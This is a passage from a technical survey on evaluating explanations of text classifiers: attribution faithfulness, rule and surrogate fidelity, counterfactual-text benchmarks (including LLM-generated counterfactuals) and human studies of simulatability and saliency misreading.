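| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Both trained networks labelled one film-review sentence positive, but only "at" and "yarn" were in the top quarter of words for both. A user who consulted both networks would get substantially different reasons for the same label.

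This doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, because classifiers that agree can still work differently, as in Rudin's example of the race-based surrogate. A classifier h that labels a review positive only if it contains "good" agrees with f except on reviews with "not" and "bad" but no "good", which may be rare. For "The food is good, not bad", the correct Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0 for h, and 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for f. An explainer that gave the same values for both would be wrong about at least one. Identical explanations are a reasonable requirement only for networks that give identical scores on every possible input, which no test set can establish.

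The comparison with untrained networks casts more doubt on the gradient methods. Their explanations of a trained network were about as similar to those of an untrained network as to those of a second network trained the same way, so they may mostly reflect the pretrained encoder that all the networks share. Only SHAP's explanations were clearly more similar between the two trained networks than between a trained and an untrained one.

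Zafar and colleagues also found that explanations of untrained networks usually beat random ones on removal tests. For an untrained BERT on film reviews, removing words in SHAP's order changed the label after 26% of the words, compared with 49% in random order. Even a network with random weights responds to some words more than others, and a faithful explainer should find those words. A good removal score is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything sensible. Zafar and colleagues recommend reporting the score for an untrained network as a baseline.

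### Conflicting verdicts and tests of the metrics

The best explainer varies from check to check. Integrated gradients was the best method overall in TextFocus. In Hase and colleagues' main results, it had lower comprehensiveness than LIME on all five datasets, both for ordinary encoders and for those trained on text with gaps. In recursive ROAR with RoBERTa, it was the best method on full film reviews and sentence pairs and the worst on the artificial stories.

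Some of this conflict arises because researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for different calculations. Mariotti and colleagues used the unknown-word token as the baseline, Hase and colleagues used the mask token, and Madsen and colleagues used zeros. Manna and Sett list a version multiplied by the input separately from one without it, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.54 and 0.19, although the standard definition includes multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. Because of such variations, Bastings and colleagues compared eight configurations. A result for "integrated gradients" is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state which baseline they used, how they treated signs and how they combined the numbers for each word.

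Newer work tests the metrics themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* edits a language model's stored knowledge to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. In its example, a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her singing is faithful, but one that cites her album sales or gives her some other occupation is unfaithful, even if it supports the same answer. Ranking such a pair is harder than ranking an attribution above random numbers, because both explanations can be fluent and sound reasonable.

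*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a fault in "soft" removal tests, which keep each word with a probability that depends on its importance score. An explainer with higher scores on average may get a better result just because more words are kept, even if it ranks the words in the same order as another explainer. The paper proposes giving all explainers the same expected probability of keeping a word.

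## Testing rules and counterfactuals against the classifier

Rules and counterfactuals predict which label the classifier will give to particular texts, so a tester can submit those texts and compare the predicted labels with the ones the classifier gives. The tester's choice of texts can determine the result.

### Precision and coverage of sufficient rules

To check a sufficient rule, the tester generates altered copies of the text that keep the rule's words and counts the labels:

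measured precision = copies with the original label / all copies.

In the running example, {good} has a precision of 1 and {not} has a precision of 0.75 when each other active word stays with probability 1/2. The empty rule, which protects no words, has a precision of 0.625, because half of the copies keep "good" and another eighth lose it but keep both "not" and "bad". Keeping "not" therefore adds only 0.125 to the baseline precision under random deletion.

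To be 95% confident that a rule's precision is at least 0.95, a tester needs 59 copies that all keep the original label, or 93 if one of them changes label. The copies should be new, because an explainer that compares many rules on the same copies tends to pick one that scored well on them partly by chance, so its own estimate of the rule's precision will usually be too high.

The deletion rate matters even more. If each word stays with probability 0.9 instead of 1/2, the precision of {not} rises to 0.99 and the empty rule's to 0.981. Both would pass a threshold of 0.95, although f hasn't changed. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the deletion rate and the baseline.

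Coverage, the other figure to measure, is the share of texts in a collection that contain all the rule's words. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) gives an example from census data, where a rule might predict an income below $50,000 for anyone under 28 who has never married, with 97% precision and 15% coverage.

A collection of real texts also allows a second measurement of precision. Suppose that 60 of 200 restaurant reviews contain "good" and 40 contain "not", and that f labels all 60 of the former and 14 of the latter positive. The coverage is 0.30 for {good} and 0.20 for {not}. On these reviews {good} still has a precision of 1, but {not} has a precision of 0.35, less than half of its precision on the altered copies. The copies all come from a text containing "good" and "bad", while most reviews that contain "not" have neither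 word. Anyone applying the rule to a new review needs the precision measured on real reviews.

### Checking a counterfactual rule

A tester checks a counterfactual rule based on removal by deleting the words it names and seeing whether the label changes. To check that the rule is minimal, the tester also deletes each smaller subset of those words, which should leave the label unchanged. For {good, not}, f returns 1 without "good", 1 without "not" and 0 without both, so the rule passes both checks.

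Testing a rule with k words takes 2^k − 1 queries, which is 63 for six words. If adding a word never lowers the score, as in f, putting the words back one at a time is enough, but a neural network's score may fall when a word is added.

### Surrogates: fidelity, coverage and complexity

Fidelity is the share of texts on which a surrogate g gives the same label as the classifier:

fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(z) = f(z)], summed over n texts z,

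where 1[…] is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The result depends on which texts the tester includes. For a surrogate, coverage means the size of the region it is supposed to describe, and complexity means the number of words, coefficients or branches it uses. The eight shortened versions of the running example show how these interact:

| Surrogate | Words used | Fidelity, at most one active word missing | Fidelity, all eight versions |
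|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0 | 4/4 | 5/8 |
| Positive if "good" is present | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Decision tree identical to f | 3 | 4/4 | 8/8 |

No single deletion changes the label, so the simplest surrogate matches f perfectly on texts close to the original, but it is useless as an explanation. The surrogate that includes "good" matches f less well on those texts, although it captures much more of what f does.

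Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), using small artificial datasets and one medical table. They drew 2,000 random points from a sphere around the input, fitted a surrogate to the classifier's labels and repeated this with spheres of different sizes. Smaller spheres generally allowed a more accurate surrogate, or an equally accurate one with fewer terms. But in one example the first feature's coefficient was positive for the largest sphere and negative for the smaller ones. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same kind of sign reversal on text when they changed LIME's bandwidth.

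Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore suggest showing the user surrogates for a range of sizes instead of looking for one correct size. They also report accuracy separately for each label, which is sensible because "always positive" is correct for every positive version of the running example and wrong for every negative one.

### CLEAR: how much change the surrogate thinks is needed

A surrogate can agree with the classifier on nearly every label and still mislead someone who wants to know what to change. White and dAvila Garcez designed CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) to measure this error. For each feature, CLEAR queries the classifier with gradually altered values until the label flips, which gives the change actually needed. It then works out from its surrogate, a regression equation, how much change should be needed:

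fidelity error = | estimated change − actual change |.

In their worked example, a network assigns a patient a 0.69 probability of having diabetes. The regression estimates that glucose must change by −0.512 on a standardised scale for the probability to reach 0.5. The network actually reaches 0.5 at a change of −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045.

They then calculated the share of such estimates with an error below 0.25, for CLEAR and for regressions fitted with LIME's procedure:

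| Data | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, flip points added to its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column is partly circular, because CLEAR fits its regression to the same points that the test uses. The column before it is the fairer comparison, and CLEAR still leads there by a wide margin. LIME was not built for this task, as White and dAvila Garcez acknowledge, but the test reveals errors that ordinary fidelity does not. On the credit data, LIME's regressions classified over 94% of the test cases correctly, yet only 12% of their estimates of the needed change were close.

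White and d'Avila Garcez tested CLEAR only on tabular data, where a value such as glucose can change a little at a time. Words can only be kept or removed whole, so a similar test for text is to ask how many words must be deleted to change the classification. For "good not bad", LIME's linear model predicts a score of 0.61 after "good" is deleted and 0.28 after "not" is deleted too. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly implies that two deletions are needed. A reader who adds up the Shapley values would expect the score to fall to 1/3 after deleting "good" and would conclude that one deletion is enough.

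CLEAR reports a regression alongside its counterfactuals because a single counterfactual doesn't give a general rule. White and d'Avila Garcez use the example of Mr Jones, whose bank would have granted him a loan if he had earned $35,000 instead of $32,000. He might also have got the loan with a salary of $33,000 and more than five years in his job. He can't learn from either counterfactual how salary and years of employment combine in the decision.

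### What to measure in a counterfactual text

Four properties matter for a full rewritten text. The first is whether it changes the label. Across n texts, the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x′)],

where x′ is the rewritten version of x. If the user asked for a particular label, only rewrites that get that label should count.

Closeness is usually based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the text makes it comparable across texts. "The food is great, not awful" differs from the running example in two of six words, a normalized distance of 1/3.

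Minimality is a stricter requirement, although many papers use the word to mean closeness. A rewrite is minimal if every edit is necessary, which a tester can check by undoing the edits. Changing "great" back to "good", or "awful" back to "bad", restores f's positive label, so both edits were needed. "The meal is great, not awful" also gets the negative label, but changing "meal" back to "food" makes no difference. A reader who saw only this rewrite might suspect that the word "meal" contributed to the negative label. Language models often polish a sentence while rewriting it, which can introduce unnecessary edits like this one.

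Fluency is how natural the text sounds, and researchers usually estimate it with perplexity. A language model, often GPT-2, reads the text and gives each token z_i a probability based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(z_i | earlier tokens) ), for a text of n tokens.

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent.

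None of these measures is informative alone. A generator that rewrote every positive review as "The food was awful" would have a perfect flip rate for f and good fluency, and one that returned every text unchanged would have perfect closeness. Even a rewrite that scores well on all of them shows only that one altered text gets a different label, and other small changes may have the same effect.

### Benchmarks of counterfactual texts

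*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five generators on BERT encoders. It uses 1,000 film-review sentences and 1,000 question-sentence pairs, for which the classifier decides whether the sentence answers the question. HotFlip and CLOSS use the classifier's gradients to choose substitutions. HotFlip searches the whole vocabulary, while CLOSS searches only words that are plausible according to a language model. One version of FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo directly for a counterfactual, and the other first prompts it for the important words.

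| Generator | Flip rate: reviews | Flip rate: questions | Similarity: reviews | Similarity: questions | Perplexity: reviews | Perplexity: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| FIZLE, direct | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, important words first | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
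| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

Similarity here is 1 minus the normalised Levenshtein distance. CLOSS flipped nearly every label, while the language models wrote more fluent text but often failed on the questions. McAleese and Keane conclude that, for some tasks, one can't always tell which words matter without the classifier's gradients. The difference may be due less to gradients than to checking whether the label has flipped, since HotFlip and CLOSS keep searching until it does or they have changed 30% of the tokens, whereas FIZLE stops after writing its text.

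Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, asked whether generators that work in a latent space are worth their complexity. They explained 100 texts for each combination of three tasks and three types of classifier. Two of the six generators were their own. Growing Net replaces words with relatives from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, and Growing Language replaces them with words that have similar numerical representations. Of the others, cfGAN and XSPELLS alter a point in a latent space. These are the flip rates for the DistilBERT classifier:

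| Generator | Fake headlines | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC (masks words) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Growing Net | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Growing Language | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Polyjuice | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| XSPELLS | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| cfGAN | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Simple word replacement did about as well as the latent-space methods, or better, except on spam. Delaunay and colleagues attribute this exception to the informal language and special characters of text messages. SEDC may also do worse on spam because deleting words from an ordinary message is unlikely to turn it into spam. XSPELLS flipped many labels but made the largest changes to the text, and it took 16 to 219 seconds per explanation, compared with 1 to 11 for Growing Net.

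The fluency results are harder to believe. Measured by perplexity, cfGAN generated the most natural text of the six methods, but it changed "This is one of Polanski's best films" to "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". For the same sentence, Growing Language only replaced "best" with "worst".

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, checked perplexity against human ratings. Their classifier sorts sentences from the US central bank into those that suggest tighter policy, looser policy or neither. Three generators each produced up to five candidate counterfactuals per sentence, and the study kept the one with the highest score for the requested label. Native English speakers rated the fluency of 100 counterfactuals per generator from 1 to 5, with five ratings each.

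| Generator | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 0.31 | 91 | 3.40 |
| PPLM | 0.51 | 0.69 | 37 | 2.86 |
| RELITC | 0.74 | 0.14 | 101 | 3.43 |

PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards the requested label during generation, had the best perplexity but the worst fluency ratings, partly because it stops at a fixed length, often mid-sentence. RELITC, which masks important words and fills the gaps, had the worst perplexity but the best ratings. Across individual texts, the correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was only −0.06. The correlation for edit distance was slightly stronger, at −0.21, so texts with fewer changes tended to sound more natural.

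Central bank employees ranked the generators in the same order for fluency on a subset of five sentences. They gave all three low scores for plausibility, between 1.83 and 2.45, partly because RELITC and PPLM misused technical terms. Five sentences are too few to rank the generators on plausibility, but the evidence against perplexity doesn't depend on the employees' ratings.

### Whether the rewriter follows the classifier

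If checking matters more than gradients, a language model should do much better once its output is checked against the classifier. *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tested this with two kinds of guidance. One uses the classifier's gradients to find its most important words and adds them to the prompt. The other generates five or ten rewrites, runs the classifier on them all and keeps the closest one that flips the label. The classifiers were BERT encoders for full film reviews and for sentence pairs.

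They also trained a classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped. It was right only 17% of the time, so a rewriter had to make a review sound worse to get the label "positive". The prompts indicated that the labels were reversed. The flip rates were:

| Guidance | Llama 3.1, pairs | GPT-4o-mini, pairs | Llama 3.1, reviews | GPT-4o-mini, reviews | Llama 3.1, swapped labels | GPT-4o-mini, swapped labels |
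|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Important words | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Checking | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Checking counterfactuals against the classifier nearly doubled Llama 3.1's flip rate on sentence pairs, to about the level of MiCE (0.85), which requires training for each task. Checking needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on classifiers available only through a commercial interface. But the model still fails repeatedly on some texts. If each of ten attempts had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time, whereas the actual figure is 84%.

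When the labels were swapped, the flip rate without checking fell from 0.94 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.97 to 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on prior knowledge of sentiment than on the classifier. The size of the swap's effect is uncertain, because the swapped classifier was a logistic regression and the comparison was a BERT encoder. Using the same kind of classifier for both would have isolated the effect.

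A rewrite that flips the label shows how the classifier behaves, whatever the writer intended. But when the classifier is accurate, the flip rate mostly reflects cases where it and the language model agree about sentiment. They disagree when the classifier errs, and people most want explanations for those errors.

### Whether better highlights give better counterfactuals

Telling the two models in the table which words were important lowered their flip rates on sentence pairs. Nguyen and colleagues give a plausible reason: the words behind the current label are not necessarily the ones to change to get a different label. With this information, the models did change more of the important words, but they sometimes deleted them or replaced them with synonyms.

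Wang and colleagues were more optimistic in FitCF, concluding that the faithfulness of an attribution method is strongly linked to the quality of the counterfactuals it helps to produce. They ranked four attribution methods by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with single-word deletion, then compared these faithfulness rankings with counterfactual quality. On news articles, the ranking by sufficiency matched perfectly, and on film reviews the other two measures showed notable correlations.

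The evidence for it is weak. Four methods can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly about 4% of the time. Three measures on two datasets give six comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 23%.

More faithful explanations did not always give higher flip rates. When Qwen2.5-72B rewrote news articles, the plain gradient had the lowest comprehensiveness but the highest flip rate, at 77% against 39% to 45% for the other three methods. This may be because its rewrites changed far more of the text. When the same model rewrote film reviews, all four methods gave flip rates between 95% and 96.5%, so there was almost no difference for faithfulness to explain. Removing the important words from the prompt for film reviews lowered the flip rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

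Worked examples made more difference than the attribution method. With half as many in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's flip rate on news fell to between 13.5% and 18%. Good examples would therefore probably do more than a better attribution method to increase the number of valid counterfactuals from FitCF.

### Language models that write counterfactuals to their own labels

A language model that classifies texts can also write counterfactuals for its own decisions. The tester asks the model to label a text, then to edit the text so that it would get a different label. The tester then submits the edited text in a new conversation, so that the earlier request can't influence the new label.

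Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models usually produced valid counterfactuals that were far from minimal. When the prompt asked for a minimal change, the edits were typically too small to change the label. This trade-off held across several models and datasets. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar also report that models sometimes struggle to write counterfactuals. Even when a model produces one, the label it then gives the new text often differs from the target label.

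Wang and colleagues' results for FIZLE fit this pattern, because the same model chose the important words, wrote the text and then classified it.

| Model | News: flip rate | News: edit distance | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.5% | 0.61 | 95.5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0% | 1.14 | 86.8% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 0.22 | 92.0% | 0.43 |

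On news, the largest model made by far the smallest edits and failed most often. Wang and colleagues think it is better at recognising an article's underlying topic, so superficial edits don't affect its label. Qwen2.5-32B's results show that large edits don't guarantee success either.

A counterfactual explanation is false if its edit is too small to change the classifier's prediction, which a tester can check with one query. If the edit is larger than necessary, the explanation is true but makes it hard to see which words were decisive, and the tester has to undo some of the changes to find them.

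### Estimating the effect of a concept

Counterfactual texts can also support a more general kind of explanation. A restaurant might want to know how much a classifier's star rating depends on what reviewers say about the service, whichever words they use. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, estimate this by having a language model change one concept in a review while keeping related concepts the same. The estimated effect on a single review is

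effect = f(x′) − f(x),

where x′ is the rewritten review. Averaging over many reviews gives the effect of the concept on the classifier. In their example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with a friendly waiter. A rewrite that dropped the decor would be invalid, because the change in score could then come from either concept.

This method doesn't need the label to flip. A rewrite that leaves the score unchanged would count as a failure in a benchmark of counterfactuals, but here it is evidence that the concept had no effect on that text. In the running example, three rewrites might turn the praise for the food into criticism:

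| Rewrite | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The food is bad, not good | 1 | 0 |
| The food is not good | 1 | 0 |
| The food is awful | 0 | −1 |

The average effect is −1/3, even though every rewrite fully reverses the opinion. This correctly suggests that f responds to particular words and only loosely to the opinion they express. A single rewrite would have given an estimate of 0 or −1, so Gat and colleagues recommend averaging over several.

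They tested the method on restaurant reviews for which people had written counterfactuals by hand. The reviews cover food, service, ambiance and noise, each of which can be positive, negative or unknown, making 24 possible changes. For five classifiers, they measured the distance between the effect estimated from a generated text and the effect estimated from the human one. They also tried matching, which skips the rewriting and looks for an existing review that differs mainly in the chosen concept. The table gives errors averaged over the classifiers and three measures of distance, where lower is better:

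| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human-written counterfactuals | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts had roughly half the error of a randomly chosen review. T5, a much smaller model than ChatGPT, did best, but it had to be trained on human-written pairs. Matching was less accurate but up to 1,000 times faster, which could matter when explaining a large collection.

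Gat and colleagues also define a minimum standard, order-faithfulness, which a method meets if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect on the classifier. They prove that counterfactual methods always meet it, and that methods that rely only on patterns in existing texts can fail it. However, the proof concerns averages over ideal counterfactuals. If a language model regularly makes a review angrier when it makes the waiter rude, the estimated effect of the rudeness will include the effect of the anger, and averaging over more rewrites won't remove it.

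The method also requires someone to decide in advance which concepts matter and how they influence one another. The human-written texts used to test it are imperfect too, since an annotator may change more than the intended concept. A second test looked at the stance of tweets on topics such as feminism, with GPT-4 writing the reference counterfactuals and ChatGPT writing the ones under test. Generated texts again did better than matching, but the two models are related and may rewrite text in similar ways, so the restaurant reviews provide stronger evidence.

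## How user-friendliness is measured

Only tests on people can show whether an explanation is user-friendly. Researchers use these tests to measure whether readers understand the explanation, whether they can predict the classifier's labels, whether they do a task better or faster, whether they rely on the classifier only when it is right, and how satisfied they are.

### Understanding and prediction

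Researchers test understanding by asking people what they can infer from an explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed participants statements and asked whether each was true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. In the running example, someone who has read the sufficient rule {good} should mark "f labels 'The food is not good' positive" as true. They should mark "f labels 'The food is not bad' negative" as impossible to infer, because the rule covers only texts that contain "good".

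Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output. In forward simulation, participants predict the label of a text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, its label and an explanation, then predict the label of an altered version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare two kinds of explanation for language models: attributions put into words, and reasons that the models generate themselves. Either kind of simulation gives

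gain in simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose participants have seen the classifier f label "The food is good, not bad" as positive and must predict its labels for four altered versions. Without an explanation, they base their predictions on the meaning of the text. Given the rule {good} as the explanation, they assume that f labels a text positive exactly when it contains "good".

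| Altered text | f's label | Prediction from meaning | Prediction from {good} |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not bad | positive | positive | negative |
| The food is bad | negative | negative | negative |
| The food is not good | positive | negative | positive |
| The food is great | negative | positive | negative |

Accuracy rises from 2/4 to 3/4, a gain of 0.25. But it would fall from 1 to 1/2 with only the first two texts, which f labels sensibly, and rise from 0 to 1 with only the last two. The participants also drew conclusions from the rule about texts without "good", which it doesn't cover. This misled them about "The food is not bad" and happened to help with "The food is great".

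### Tasks, reliance and satisfaction

People who can predict a classifier's output may still work no better with it. To measure how explanations affect task performance, researchers can randomly assign people to see either the label alone or the label with an explanation, then compare their accuracy and the time they take. Both measures matter, because an explanation may save time only by leading people to stop reading the text.

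Reliance is harder to measure. *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) gives the example of a journalist who has to act on a classifier's label of a headline as true or fake. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 headlines correctly. Without explanations, the journalist accepts 60 of the 80 correct labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives 70 correct decisions. With explanations, the journalist accepts 76 correct labels and 16 wrong ones, which gives 80 correct decisions. The journalist makes more correct decisions with explanations but catches only 4 of the classifier's errors instead of 10, and accepting every label would also have given 80 correct decisions. A test of reliance should therefore report separately how often people accept correct labels and how often they accept wrong ones.

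Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Xuan and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that an explanation was easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. Other questionnaires cover trust, but trust ratings don't measure reliance, since people may say they trust a classifier and still overrule it. Ratings also can't replace tests of performance. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found no evidence that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped people simulate a model.

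### Other things that can change the result

An explanation may reveal the model's prediction, which participants in a forward simulation test are supposed to guess. LIME's explanations, for instance, can include the predicted probability, so a participant who sees one beside the test text only has to copy the prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore showed participants explanations for one set of texts and tested forward simulation on another.

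They also balanced the test texts between correct and incorrect predictions. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, and an accurate classifier usually agrees with them, so in an unbalanced test they could predict most of its outputs without an explanation. The four texts in the table above are balanced in this way. Hase and Bansal also required participants to answer every question. If participants could skip questions, a careful reader of {good} would answer only for "The food is not good" and score 100%, although the rule does not help with the other three texts.

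Practice can also improve people's predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test to see whether people predict a model better after seeing its explanations. Part of any gain may come from doing the task a second time, which could be measured with a control group that does both rounds without explanations. Xuan and colleagues showed each participant four kinds of explanation in random order, with a different disease and patient for each. Scores did not rise as participants went through the survey.

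Visual design is hard to keep constant across types of explanation. Xuan and colleagues showed each explanation in its usual format, such as a bar chart for feature importance and a sentence for a counterfactual. This is realistic, but some of the differences they found may be due to the format rather than the type of explanation. People may also prefer one highlight to another only because it marks more text. Testers can control for this by fixing the number of highlighted words and including random highlights of the same length.

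### Three tasks for text classifiers

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed three tasks and used them to compare nine explainers, two of which chose text at random. The classifiers were convolutional networks. One set labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Each explanation consisted of up to three words, or up to three phrases of two to four words, for each label it supported.

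In the first task, participants saw a text that two networks had labelled the same way, along with each network's highlights, and chose the more reasonable network. One network was clearly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.90 against 0.81 on reviews and 0.94 against 0.85 on abstracts. In the second task, participants saw only the highlighted words or phrases and guessed the text's label. A guess counted as correct if it matched the network's label, even if that label was wrong. The third task used texts the network had classified with low confidence. Participants saw the network's label, its probabilities, and evidence for and against the label, but not the text itself, and guessed the true label.

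A confident correct answer scored 1 and an unconfident one 0.5, with the same amounts deducted for wrong answers. The first two tasks also allowed "no preference", which scored 0. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Three crowdworkers answered each question about reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student answered each question about abstracts. There were 367 participants for reviews and 121 for abstracts. The table gives average scores for six of the explainers:

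| Explainer | Better network: reviews | Better network: abstracts | Network's label: reviews | Network's label: abstracts | True label: reviews | True label: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME (words) | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP (phrases) | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
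| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output back through its layers to the words. Grad-CAM-Text is a gradient method, and the decision trees are surrogates for the network's final layers.

LIME did best at conveying the network's label, and it scored 0.64 on both datasets even when that label was wrong. However, this task doesn't measure whether the network used the highlighted words. For the hotel-review classifier that responds only to exclamation marks, falsely highlighting "lovely" and "spotless" would get a perfect score, but participants who saw only the exclamation mark highlighted would probably have to guess the label.

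None of the explainers helped people much in choosing the better network. On reviews, the best score was 0.07, not significantly above the score for random words, and the crowdworkers agreed poorly with one another.

The third task also tests reliance, because participants could see the network's label. On reviews, LIME scored 0.50 when that label was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, and random words scored similarly, at 0.53 and −0.43. Participants evidently tended to follow the network whichever words they saw. LRP's phrases did somewhat better on abstracts, partly because they could expose a mistake. In one case the network had labelled a computer science abstract as physics, and the supposed evidence included "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised the phrase and confidently chose computer science.

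When two explanations seemed equally good, participants also tended to prefer the one with more highlighted passages. In the second task, random phrases from abstracts scored 0.29, while single words selected by LRP scored 0.26. Highlighting phrases therefore gives an explanation an advantage unrelated to the quality of its attribution.

### How readers misread highlights

These tasks show whether people succeed when given a highlight, but not how they interpret it. To ask people directly, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word coloured according to an importance score. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model", on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so any link between ratings and features such as word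 length had to come from the readers. A statistical model then separated the effect of colour from that of other factors.

Colour had by far the strongest effect, so participants understood the basic idea. But their importance ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that long words seem important because they fill a larger coloured box. Word length also distorted ratings in a German study with 25 participants and in an English study with 60 participants that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. A word's position in its sentence mattered only in the German study. The German study and the first English one also showed a practice effect, with ratings rising as participants worked through the sentences.

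Participants' own opinions also affected the ratings. In the first English study, they gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. Readers could discount an exclamation mark in the same way, even when it was the only thing the classifier used.

In the third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars of equal width above the words, which removed the effect of word length. They also adjusted the colours to compensate for the expected misreading, which removed the drift over time but introduced a different distortion from word length. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects.

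Neighbouring words can also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the rating task with sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed 64 participants who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values. With random scores, a word on the left in the same phrase shifted the rating towards its own importance, so a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a strongly coloured one. With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right and could be in either direction. Jacovi and colleagues say their study shows that such effects exist but does not provide a way to predict them for every text.

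A faithful attribution can still mislead a reader. Suppose a classifier gives "friendly" and "fun" the same weight, and an explainer correctly assigns both a score of 0.5. A reader who is influenced by word length will conclude that "friendly" mattered more. Removal tests can't detect this error, because they compare the scores with the classifier, and the error arises only when someone reads the colours that show those scores.

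### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

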